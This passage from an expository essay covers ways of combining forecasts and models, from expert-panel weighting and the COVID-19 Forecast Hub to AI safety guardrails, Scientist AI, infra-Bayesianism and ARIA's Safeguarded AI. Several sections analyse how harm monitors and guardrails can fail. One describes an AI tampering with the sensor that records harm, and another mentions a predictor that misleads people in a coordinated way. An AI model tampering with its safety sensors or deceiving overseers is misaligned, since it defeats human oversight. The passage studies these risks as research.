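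Performance weights help less when people want only a best guess. Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted forecast and 1.46 times that of an equally weighted average of the experts' full distributions. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for their uncertainty and combining whole distributions. Performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%. In the beef example, the average of the medians was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to the true value of 200.

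Other critics doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to base weights on it. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to a critical evaluation by Bolger and Rowe, objects that they did not use the public data on experts' performance. These data do favour the classical model, but Cooke is an author of the two largest recent analyses, and both judge success mainly by the model's own score.

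### Real differences in skill and unstable weights

Some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, not just luckier in the questions or less tired on the day. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the average calibration of a real panel should exceed that of 95% of its shuffled versions in about 2.5 of the 49 panels, but it did so in 20.

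Cooke and colleagues also conclude from this that equal weights cannot be as good as performance weights. That does not follow, because experts can differ in skill and a dozen questions can still be too few to show reliably who is better.

An example that Cooke and colleagues give, from a 2018 panel on ice sheets, shows how unreliable the weights can be. The panel had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which allow 560 ways to set the weights on 13 questions and test them on the other three. Only eight experts ever received any weight. For seven of them, it ranged from zero to all of the panel's weight, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests support the weighting method but not the particular weights a panel ends up with.

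Performance weighting works best when a panel has an outstanding member. In panels whose best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, performance weights beat equal weights by a factor of 2.1 on average, compared with 1.2 in the other panels.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in April 2020 as a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, over 90 teams contributed. Every week, teams submitted forecasts of deaths, cases or hospitalisations, and the Hub combined them into one forecast that the CDC published.

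For deaths, each team gave 23 quantiles, such as the number that deaths had a 90% chance of staying below. At first the Hub averaged the teams' values for each quantile. In July 2020 it switched to the median, because teams occasionally submitted wild forecasts, and a single one can badly distort an average but hardly affects a median. In February 2021, for example, a backlog of deaths reported in Ohio led to forecasts that differed by several orders of magnitude.

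The Hub judged forecasts by the weighted interval score, for which lower is better. The score adds the widths of a forecast's intervals and a penalty for each interval that misses the true value. If a 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, the width adds 20 and the penalty adds 40, which is four times the distance of 10 between the outcome and the interval, for a total of 60. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is 40 instead of four. The penalty grows with the size of the miss but is always finite, whereas the log score gives an infinite penalty if a forecast assigned zero probability to what happened.

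Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models of deaths over 79 weeks. They divided each model's score by that of a baseline that projected the latest weekly count to continue, so lower is better. The equally weighted combination scored 0.61, and the best two individual models scored 0.63 and 0.64. Ten models, including the baseline, scored 1 or higher.

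The combination weighted the models equally, although they differed greatly in average skill. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was in the better half more than 75% of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, but the models were more useful at the longer range, where 19 of them beat the baseline's average score, compared with only 11 at one week.

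### When the weights arrived too late

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether the Hub could do better by weighting models on their record. Each week they picked the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave model $m$ the weight

$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\theta R_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta R_j}},$$

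where $R_m$ is the model's score relative to the baseline. With $\theta=0$ the ten weights are equal. With $\theta=5$, a model that scores 0.6 gets 7.4 times the weight of one that scores 1.0. They chose $\theta$ afresh every week as the value at which the combined forecast would have done best over the same 12 weeks.

The formula resembles tempered Bayesian weighting, with $\theta$ as the learning rate. But it averages scores over a moving window, so one model doesn't end up with all the weight just because the record gets longer.

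Ray and colleagues chose this version after trying many others on data up to April 2021, then tested it on new forecasts. The table compares the weighted median with the equally weighted one.

| Test | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| US, July 2020 to April 2021 (development) | Weights better | Weights better |
| US, May 2021 to March 2022 (new forecasts) | Weights better | Weights worse |
| Europe, May 2021 to March 2022 (new forecasts) | Weights worse | Weights worse |

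A few models forecast US deaths well throughout, and the performance-weighted forecast beat the equally weighted one in nearly every week. Rising cases give early warning of rising deaths, and the best models used this. Case forecasters had no comparable early signal, and many of the case models with good records simply extended the recent trend.

In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave. It had the best score by a wide margin, and its weight rose. A few weeks later the wave began to subside, but the model predicted further growth and had the worst score of all. The same happened in January 2022, when a model that had predicted the rise of the Omicron wave forecast too many cases near its peak. Both times the weights shifted towards a model just as it began to fail, much as the trader who copied whichever rival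 was richer lost money.

Ray and colleagues calculated in hindsight the best weights for each week. One week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's, so past scores were little help in weighting forecasts of cases.

They then tried limiting the weight of any one model. With a limit of 0.2 or 0.3, forecasts of cases improved greatly, mainly near the peaks of waves. A limit of 0.1, which gives all ten models equal weight, was too strict. The Hub had already switched to weighted forecasts for deaths in November 2021, and it added a limit of 0.3 in January 2022. Ray and colleagues warn that they found the benefit of the limit in data they had already seen.

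In Europe, about half of the models covered only a few countries. Choosing the ten best models overall left some countries with forecasts from only a few of the ten, which may explain why the weights did worse in Europe. Ray and colleagues also report that equal weights have often done about as well as trained ones for seasonal diseases such as influenza, where many years of data are often available.

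### The classical model applied to epidemic forecasts

Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, treated 22 of the Hub's models as a panel of experts. They used forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead during 2021 and set weights separately for each of 49 states.

The CDC's forecast, which was an equally weighted median for most of that year, had a typical combined score of 0.32. A forecast using the classical model's weights scored 0.21, and an equally weighted average of the models' full distributions scored 0.01. The method of combining forecasts can therefore matter more than the weights. The CDC's score was about 30 times that of the other equally weighted forecast, but only about 1.5 times that of the performance-weighted one.

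The classical model did better on calibration alone. A standard test at the 5% level rejected the CDC's forecast in 12 states and the performance-weighted forecast in none. But Colonna and colleagues appear to have used the same weeks to set the weights and to score the forecasts, which favours performance weighting. In the 33 expert panels, the same practice had more than doubled the apparent gain from performance weighting.

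Combining quantiles worked well for the Hub but poorly for expert panels. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging their quantiles gives 5 to 6, which both experts think is almost certainly wrong.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists had long known that equal weights are hard to beat. Clemen asked why in a 1989 review, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the term in its title to a 2004 paper by Stock and Watson. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, Stock and Watson found that the best weighting schemes often responded little or not at all to the data.

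The usual explanation is that errors in the estimated weights cost more than better weights could gain. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors that average zero, with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$. The best weight on the first is $w^*=v_2/(v_1+v_2)$. If the system uses a weight that is off by $\delta$, the variance of the combined error rises by

$$\delta^2\,(v_1+v_2).$$

Equal weights also differ from the best weights by a fixed amount, while estimated weights differ by a random amount that shrinks as the record of past forecasts grows. The table shows the expected squared error if the system estimates both variances from 30 past forecasts with normally distributed errors.

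| Error variances | Best weight on the first | Squared error: best weights | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.564 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.82 |

In the first row, even perfect weights would reduce the error by less than 1%, and the estimated weights increase it by about 2.5%. The estimated weights beat equal weights only after about 120 forecasts. In the second row, one forecaster is so much better that 30 forecasts are plenty. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes work by Elliott showing that the possible gain is often too small to make up for the error in estimating the weights.

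This helps explain why the records differ. Colson and Cooke found that the calibration scores of the best and worst experts on a panel differed by a factor of 890,000 on average, so even a dozen seed questions can identify some poor judges of uncertainty. Economic forecasters often differ much less. The Hub's models of cases had a different problem, which was that the best weights kept changing.

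Small differences between weighting schemes are also hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that when two combinations use the same models, uncertainty about those models can easily hide even large differences due to the weights. A test may therefore fail to detect a real advantage for performance weights.

### Panels of AI models

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies the classical model to a panel of language models. The models' answers to seed questions determine their weights, which can differ by subject. These weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, but were not best on every measure. Majority votes and equal averages were competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile when the panel included unreliable models, which the seed questions identified.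 Even a small set of seed questions was useful, and more questions made the weights for each subject steadier.

The same procedure could weight people and AI models on one panel, but good seed questions would be harder to find. A seed question works only if the experts don't know the answer. For a language model, the answer must be absent from its training data and from anything it can look up. Otherwise the model could get a high weight for recalling answers, and that weight would then apply to its forecasts on questions that nobody can answer yet.

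### From forecasters to principals

An AI system that weights its principals' forecasts faces the same statistical problem as the Hub. If the principals are about equally good at forecasting, or their skill changes quickly, equal weights are likely to predict better. Performance weights are more promising when one principal has been clearly better for a long time under conditions that still hold. A limit on each weight can help, but the Hub's limit of 0.3 cannot work with fewer than four principals, because the weights must add up to one.

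None of these studies tested how to treat the interests of people who predict badly. An expert on the ice-sheet panel whose weight fell to zero lost influence over an estimate of sea level but did not lose any protection from the sea. If a shared robot used the same weights to decide whom to serve, an owner could get everything or nothing depending on their answers to three seed questions. A better forecast score would not show that this was fair or that the owners would accept it.

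Even for forecasts alone, one score may not suit every user. Ray and colleagues note that some users mainly need to know when a wave will begin, while others need to know how high it will peak. In the summer of 2021, a hospital manager deciding when to hire extra nurses would have wanted to rely on Karlen-pypm in July, but would have done better to ignore it in August when deciding when to let them go.

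## Safety checks that keep several models in play

A combined forecast doesn't show what each model predicts. A safety check can instead examine each model's prediction about a proposed action and block the action if any plausible model predicts too much harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions under which such a check is reliable.

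Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories about the world all fit the available data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. If the members vote on whether an action is harmful, the correct member may lose. If the committee instead uses the highest chance of harm that any member predicts, its estimate cannot be lower than the correct member's. But one needlessly anxious member can then block a harmless action. Real theories also differ in how well they fit the data, so Bengio and colleagues use posterior weights to decide whose warnings count.

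### Whose warnings count

Suppose four theories started with equal weights, which the data have since changed. Each theory also predicts the chance that a proposed action will cause harm.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted chance of harm | Weight × chance | In the cautious set if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1% | 0.006 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 3% | 0.009 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.08 |
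| 4 | 0.02 | 90% | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The weighted average of the four predictions is 4.9%, so a system that blocks actions above 5% would allow this one.

One of the two bounds in the 2024 paper is the prediction of the theory whose weight times predicted chance of harm is largest. Here that is theory 4, so the bound is 90%. The argument assumes that the observations are independent draws from a process that one of the theories describes exactly. With enough data, the correct theory has more weight than any other. If another theory still has a larger product, it must predict a higher chance of harm, because its weight is smaller. So from some point on, the bound is never too low, but the theorem doesn't establish when that point comes.

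The other bound also holds when observations depend on one another, as they do when a system's actions affect what it sees. It uses a cautious set of theories. List the theories from the highest weight to the lowest, and choose a number $\alpha$ between zero and one. The $n$-th theory is in the set if

$$w_{(n)}\;\ge\;\alpha\,\bigl(w_{(1)}+w_{(2)}+\dots+w_{(n)}\bigr).$$

To be in the set, a theory therefore needs at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The system uses the highest chance of harm that any theory in the set predicts. In the example, that chance is 3% if $\alpha$ is 0.1, 20% if it is 0.05 and 90% if it is 0.01.

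Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the correct theory's starting weight, the correct theory stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as it stays, the estimate is never too low. If four theories start with equal weights and the accepted risk of losing the correct one is 5%, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0125, and the system has to use the estimate of 90%.

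The proof uses one divided by the correct theory's weight, which does not rise on average when the data come from that theory. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, a buyer could expect to profit by holding the share until then. The correct theory's weight therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its starting value. The weights never sum to more than one, so this bound is enough to keep the theory in the set.

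### A bandit that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose rewards are unknown. Each of the ten arms had a random list of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features counted, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. The agent started with equal weights on all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updated them after every reward. It chose arms at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards.

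If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Episodes also ended after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejected every arm. The explosion limit was roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the agent sought the same high rewards that caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a company whose profits conflict with safety.

The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails. Each guardrail rejected any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold.

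| Guardrail | Estimate it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | True chance of an explosion | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Average | Weighted average over theories | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones; usually less reward than cheating |
| Cautious set | Highest chance in the set | Strongly dependent on $\alpha$ |
| Largest product | Prediction of the theory with the largest product | About as cautious as the set with a low $\alpha$ |

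Even the cheating guardrail often let the agent die with a 10% threshold. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death 25 times has a 93% chance of dying, so a limit on each action does not by itself limit the total risk.

With $\alpha$ near one, the cautious set contained little more than the leading theory, so the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and the agent died often. The agent also earned more up to a point, but at a threshold of 10%, early deaths eventually reduced its total reward. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. With $\alpha$ in between, the guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes better on both deaths and reward and sometimes worse on both. The experiment therefore does not show that keeping the theories separate gives a better trade-off than averaging them.

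With 1,024 equal starting weights, the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.00005, and it gives no guarantee when $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random and no guardrail intervened. At larger $\alpha$, the cautious set's estimate was at least as high as the true chance of an explosion much more often than the theorem guarantees. But much of this success came from fairly safe arms. For arms with a 50% chance of an explosion, the estimates at large $\alpha$ were usually too low.

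The true hidden list was always one of the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment did not test what happens when every theory is wrong.

### When no member of the committee is right

Bengio and colleagues note that if the correct theory is missing, the weight still concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence, as in Berk's theorem. Their harm bounds do not apply in this case, because a theory can have the smallest divergence and still badly underestimate harm.

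Suppose a household robot watches a family cook on an old stove every day. It is allowed to take over the cooking once its guardrail estimates that the daily chance of a fire is below 0.05%. The robot has two theories, and both are wrong.

| Outcome | True chance | Calm theory | Cautious theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good meal | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Burnt meal | 19.9% | 19.999% | 29% |
| Fire | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1% |

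The calm theory puts the chance of a fire a hundred times too low, but it has the smaller KL divergence, 0.004 against 0.030, because it predicts ordinary meals better. The log odds move towards it by about 0.026 a day on average. If the theories start with equal weights and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the cautious theory typically drops out of the set after about 180 days. The estimated chance of a fire then falls from 1% to 0.001%, and the robot starts cooking at twice the permitted risk.

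A fire would multiply the cautious theory's odds by a thousand, which could bring it back into the set early on. But fires happen only once in a thousand days on average. After a thousand days without one, the calm theory's lead is normally so large that the cautious theory would stay far outside the set even after a fire. Reducing $\alpha$ to one in a million only delays the cautious theory's removal until about day 530.

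The proof's guarantee applies only to the correct theory, which generates the data, and not to a theory that is merely cautious. More data can therefore make the guardrail less safe, because the warnings come from a theory that predicts meals badly and so loses weight.

Slower learning would help here. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior limits how much the data can count in total. With a limit of 100 observations, the odds would settle at about 13 to 1, and the cautious theory would keep about 7% of the weight and stay in the set. The estimated chance of a fire would be ten times too high, but the robot would not take over the cooking. This works only because one of the two theories overestimates the chance of a fire. If both underestimated it, no weights could produce a high enough estimate.

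The cautious set has a clear advantage when the data do not separate the theories at all. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about whether harm has occurred with a theory about whether a sensor has recorded harm. As long as the sensor works, both predict the same observations, so the data favour neither. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are very likely to be in the set. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the sensor as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Stopping that attempt is important because, once the sensor has failed, its data favour the theory about the sensor's records, perhaps dramatically.

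Every theory the safety check uses has to assign probabilities to everything the system observes, including many details unrelated to harm. Bengio and colleagues list partial theories as an open problem. They point out that people reason cautiously about what could go wrong without explaining the whole world, and suggest looking for bounds that need only such partial explanations. These bounds might remove the need for a single model that is right about everything.

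### Scientist AI

Bengio's group has since included the guardrail in a larger design called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presented this design as a safer path than building superintelligent agents, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues developed it further at LawZero in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The system estimates the probability that individual statements in ordinary language are true, and a second component proposes other statements that might help explain the answer. For example, a sketch of a proof may help the system judge whether a mathematical conjecture is true. This goes some way towards partial theories, since the system can reason about a question without writing out a complete model of the world.

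The design also separates claims from facts. If Ana says that coat sales follow last year's pattern, the system records that she said so. It separately estimates, from all the evidence, the probability that sales really follow that pattern. The system would thus treat a principal's model as something to explain and would not have to accept it.

But the true model may still be missing. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior can be mistaken if the models are misspecified, the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. Their main theorem concerns a different danger, a predictor that misleads people in a coordinated way after training. The theorem's upper bound on the chance of this is the share of such predictors among all those with a similar training loss, multiplied by how much training might favour them. Safety here is judged by the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues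 say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computation.

The new guardrail also compares the predictor's estimate of the added harm with a threshold, without first searching for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. The average guardrail in the bandit setting works similarly. In the kitchen example, even a perfect approximation of the posterior would still come to give a low estimate of the risk of fire.

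### Choosing by the worst case in a set

Another approach gives the models no weights. The system treats a set of probabilities as possible, works out how each action would do under every one of them, and picks the action whose worst result is best. Economists call uncertainty Knightian when there are no good grounds for assigning probabilities to the possibilities.

The two coin forecasters put the probability of heads at 40% and 65%. If the system treats every probability in that range as possible, a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents in the worst case. The system therefore refuses the ticket at 45 cents, although it is actually worth 50 cents, and buys it at 38 cents.

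If the true probability lies within the range, a ticket is worth at least its worst-case value, even if the probability changes from toss to toss. The Bayesian weights adjusted slowly when someone swapped the fair coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time, but the range from 40% to 65% already includes that probability.

The worst case also depends on what else the system holds. Suppose the dealer also sells a ticket on tails for 45 cents. On its own, this ticket is worth only 35 cents in the worst case. Together the two tickets cost 90 cents and always pay $1, so the system buys both.

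Worst-case choice can stop a shared robot from making a bet like the one over the cake. Suppose the robot treats every chance of red between Bob's 10% and Alice's 90% as possible. Betting on the colour could leave either owner with an expected utility of 3, while splitting the cake gives both 20. If the robot weights both owners equally, it splits the cake. This protects them from their own errors but also prevents the cooperation that Critch wanted to make possible.

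### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning built on such sets. It addresses problems that arise when an agent did not initially consider the true environment possible. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* traces the theory to the research agenda of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy.

Worst-case choice can make a system abandon a good plan. Suppose a bag holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the system must choose between two tickets. One pays $90 if the ball is black or yellow, and is worth $60 on average whatever the proportion. The other pays $90 if the ball is red or yellow, and could be worth as little as $30 on average. The system takes the black-or-yellow ticket because its worst-case value is higher.

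Before showing the ball, the person says that it isn't yellow and offers to swap the tickets. If the system updates every possible proportion by Bayes' rule, the worst case for its own ticket is now zero, because there may be no black balls. The worst case for the other ticket is $30, if there are 60 black balls, so the system swaps. But a plan to swap whenever the ball isn't yellow amounts to choosing the red-or-yellow ticket from the start, which the system had good reason to reject.

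The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping track of what the system would have earned if the ball had been yellow. If there are $k$ black balls, there are $60-k$ yellow ones, which add $60-k$ dollars to the original value of either ticket. The black balls add $k$ dollars to the system's own ticket, for a total of 60 dollars whatever $k$ is. The red balls add 30 dollars to the other ticket, for a total of $90-k$ dollars, which can be as low as 30 dollars, so the system keeps its own ticket.

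In general, each member of the set consists of a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. The value of a plan with reward $f$ is

$$\min_{(\lambda,\mu,b)}\bigl(\lambda\,E_\mu[f]+b\bigr).$$

After an observation, each member keeps the part of its distribution that agrees with the observation, and the value of what might have happened instead is added to its offset. The results are then rescaled, which does not affect the choice. The framework can also combine sets using ordinary weights when there are grounds for choosing them. If every set has only one member, the update is the same as Bayes' rule.

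In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It handles problems with a limited number of outcomes, in which actions do not change the situation the agent faces next. The agent stores only the corners of each set, since the other members never determine the worst case. In a test with unweighted uncertainty, its worst-case regret (the reward an agent misses by not following the best policy) was lower than that of classical learning agents.

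### Models that commit to less

An individual model can also be easier to get right if it predicts a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In the lock-in example, action 1 succeeded 50% of the time and action 2 succeeded 65% of the time, and both advisers' forecasts were wrong. Suppose a third adviser says only that action 1 succeeds between 40% and 60% of the time and action 2 between 60% and 70%. This forecast is less precise, but it is true and is enough to choose the better action.

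*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies systems that learn from such models. Each model gives every action a convex set of probability distributions, which means the set includes every mixture of its members. On each round, the environment may use any distribution in the chosen action's set, and which one it uses may depend on everything that has happened so far. A model counts as true if the environment always uses distributions from that model's sets, so several models can be true at once.

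The theory compares the system's total reward with what a true model guarantees. If model $M$ promises an average reward of at least $f^M(a)$ for action $a$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$T\max_a f^M(a)-\text{expected total reward},$$

in the least favourable environment that the model allows. The third adviser's model guarantees a success rate of 60% from action 2, so a learner with low regret must eventually average close to 60% or better. If the learner is locked into action 1, its regret grows by 0.20 per round forever, because the model allows that action to succeed as rarely as 40% of the time.

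Appel and Kosoy prove that regret can be kept from growing faster than about $\sqrt T$ in two families of problems. The first is tasks that restart after each episode and have a limited number of states and actions, and the second is a version of the bandit in which the models have a linear structure. If such a bound allows a shortfall of 30 successes after 1,000 rounds, it allows 300 after 100,000, so the shortfall per round drops from 3 percentage points to 0.3. Their method, part of which imitates a prediction market, is not computationally efficient, so the results show that learning is possible in principle but don't provide a practical way to run a large system.

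The models can be vague where people know little. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that uses ordinary probabilities for its own movements and for objects, and sets of probabilities for people, whose behaviour may change in response to the robot. Adding a vague model does not spoil the guarantee from a more precise one. Suppose a fourth adviser says, correctly, that every action succeeds between 0% and 100% of the time. The learner must still do about as well as the third adviser's model promises. If the system instead merged all the advisers' models into one unweighted set, the fourth adviser's model would reduce every action's worst-case success rate to zero.

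### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, outlined how many people might build and use models of this kind together. (davidad is David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.) In this early draft, which he later marked as largely outdated, AI services write models of the world from data and human ideas. People review the models much as programmers review code. Some of the services look for events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising, which helps to expose mistakes.

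A version-control system, like those used for software, records who has reviewed each part of the model, where people defer to one another and where they "agree to disagree". A separate system does the same for preferences. Other components search for policies and test each one against pessimistic simulations from the whole class of models. A bargaining program then calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal one. The stakeholders decide together whether to deploy it.

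The draft doesn't specify how a recorded disagreement changes the class of models. The class could include both sides' models, everything between them, or only what both sides accept. The draft also doesn't specify whether the bargaining program should calculate a stakeholder's gains using the shared models or that person's own beliefs. If the program used each person's own beliefs, Alice and Bob would want to bet on the cake again.

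The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) turned these ideas into a research programme. Its founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within agreed safety limits. AI assistants and human experts would write the world models together. Teams of people would then have to audit the models, because every safety proof assumes the model is right about what can happen. The modelling language would allow both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty because, Dalrymple argues, some sets of possibilities have no natural probabilities, not even equal ones.

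Diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks, with help from proposed bargaining solutions. While the system runs, a monitor would compare new data with the model, and a backup policy would take over if the main policy failed its safety verification. Dalrymple gives no rule for how much to widen a set when experts disagree, or for when to remove a model that predicts badly. The programme partly avoided the issue by looking for early applications with a solid scientific consensus. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) reports that workshop participants had a mathematical way to combine the two kinds of uncertainty, but did not yet know whether one proposed extension would be useful in practice.

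Dalrymple has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities soon. By the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann had become the director and Dalrymple a technical adviser. She reports there that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for writing and checking models and proofs, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

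The £59 million programme is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. A program's behaviour depends mostly on its code and the machine it runs on, so these projects may reveal little about how to handle disagreements over markets, ecosystems or people. Ammann keeps both kinds of uncertainty in the modelling language and still lists combining stakeholders' preferences as an open challenge. She adds that scientific models with uncertain causes may need consistency checks instead of proofs of correctness.

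### Too cautious, or still missing the truth

Choosing by the worst case can make a system too cautious to be useful. In an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic asked, "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?" The same problem occurred on a small scale in the bandit, where using a very inclusive set of models meant rejecting almost every arm.

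A defender of the proposal replied that people can be unsure of every complete model and still be confident about partial claims. Nobody can guess the floor plan of a randomly chosen building, but it almost certainly has a door and a roof. If every plausible model predicts that an action is safe, their other differences don't matter. This answer fails where the models make different predictions about the harm. Bengio and colleagues list excess caution as an open problem for their guardrail, and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

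In a system with several principals, caution over an unweighted set of models also gives each person a veto. Anyone can block an action by submitting a model that predicts it will lead to disaster, however badly that model has predicted everything else. Someone who dislikes the action for other reasons has a motive to do this. Posterior weights reduce this power, but they can also remove an honest warning, as the kitchen example shows. The system needs some way to judge whether a model that predicts badly in general might still be right about a particular danger.

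The critic in the online discussion also thought that caution adds little, because the main difficulty is getting models that predict well at all. If a world model cannot distinguish safe code from code with a hidden vulnerability, a cautious system can never run code. The defender answered that the model needs to predict only what matters for safety. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the Earth's climate. The critic replied that for more ambitious tasks, almost anything might affect the outcome that matters. Each point seems right in some cases, and the bridge is easier because engineers already know which forces to consider.

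A set of models can also be too narrow. Suppose a coin is fair, but the forecasters put the chance of heads at 40% and 42%, so the whole range between them is too low. A ticket that pays $1 on tails then seems to be worth at least 58 cents, so a worst-case system buys it for 55 cents and loses 5 cents on average each time. Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. The same critic pointed out that a large collection of neural networks may all rely on the same misleading pattern in their training data.

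Defenders do not promise that the set will include the exact truth. A reader's comment summarising the Open Agency Architecture described a convex set of models "that hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". The reader added that much of the work is finding sets wide enough to expose a dangerous policy but narrow enough to permit a useful one, and thought a small example should be possible. According to the reader, davidad agreed and planned to produce one.

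Monitoring can reveal that every model in the set is wrong, but only if the error affects something the system observes in time. If a coin lands heads half the time and every model puts the chance at 42% or less, a monitor would soon detect the mismatch. In the kitchen example, the calm theory predicts good and burnt meals almost perfectly, so a monitor would be unlikely to raise an alarm before the first fire.

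## A planner who fears that everyone is wrong

Welfare economists study a related problem in which no data arrive to show that a model is bad. A planner must choose a policy for people who disagree about both the facts and what they want, and the planner suspects that all their beliefs are distorted. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) opens with the example of regulating AI, where some experts expect medical advances and others fear mass unemployment or even human extinction. Mudekereza concludes that a planner who wants protection against distorted beliefs should adopt one person's belief, never a blend of several people's beliefs. The argument builds on seventy years of work on combining people's preferences.

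### Harsanyi's theorem and how it fails

In 1955, John Harsanyi considered a society in which everyone agrees on the probabilities. Each person maximises expected utility, and so does the planner. The planner also obeys the Pareto principle, so if everyone prefers one policy to another, the planner does too. Harsanyi proved that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities,

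$$u_0=\sum_i \beta_i u_i+\gamma,$$

where no weight $\beta_i$ is negative and $\gamma$ is a constant. The reason is that a policy gives each person an expected utility, and the planner's ranking can depend only on these numbers. Choosing between two policies by a coin toss averages everyone's numbers, including the planner's, and a weighted sum fits this pattern. The theorem leaves the weights open.

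The theorem applies only when probabilities are known. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, point out that a war or financial crisis in 2060 may have no objective probability, so reasonable people can hold different beliefs about it. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) showed that when beliefs differ in this way, the planner cannot satisfy the Pareto principle without becoming a dictator.

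Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and Ben thinks there is a 70% chance. Whether Ana buys an umbrella matters only to her, so the planner must agree with her choice at every price, and can do so only by putting the chance of rain at 20%. By the same reasoning about Ben's umbrella, the planner must put it at 70%. A planner with a single belief can satisfy both requirements only by giving Ana or Ben no weight. Critch's shared robot avoids this conflict because it judges each owner's interests by that owner's beliefs.

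Letting people hold sets of probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of such preferences, the impossibility returns if one person's most plausible belief differs even slightly from the others'. Pivato and Tchouante report Hayashi's result that if everyone chooses by the worst case, the Pareto principle implies dictatorship even when they all have the same beliefs.

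### Spurious unanimity

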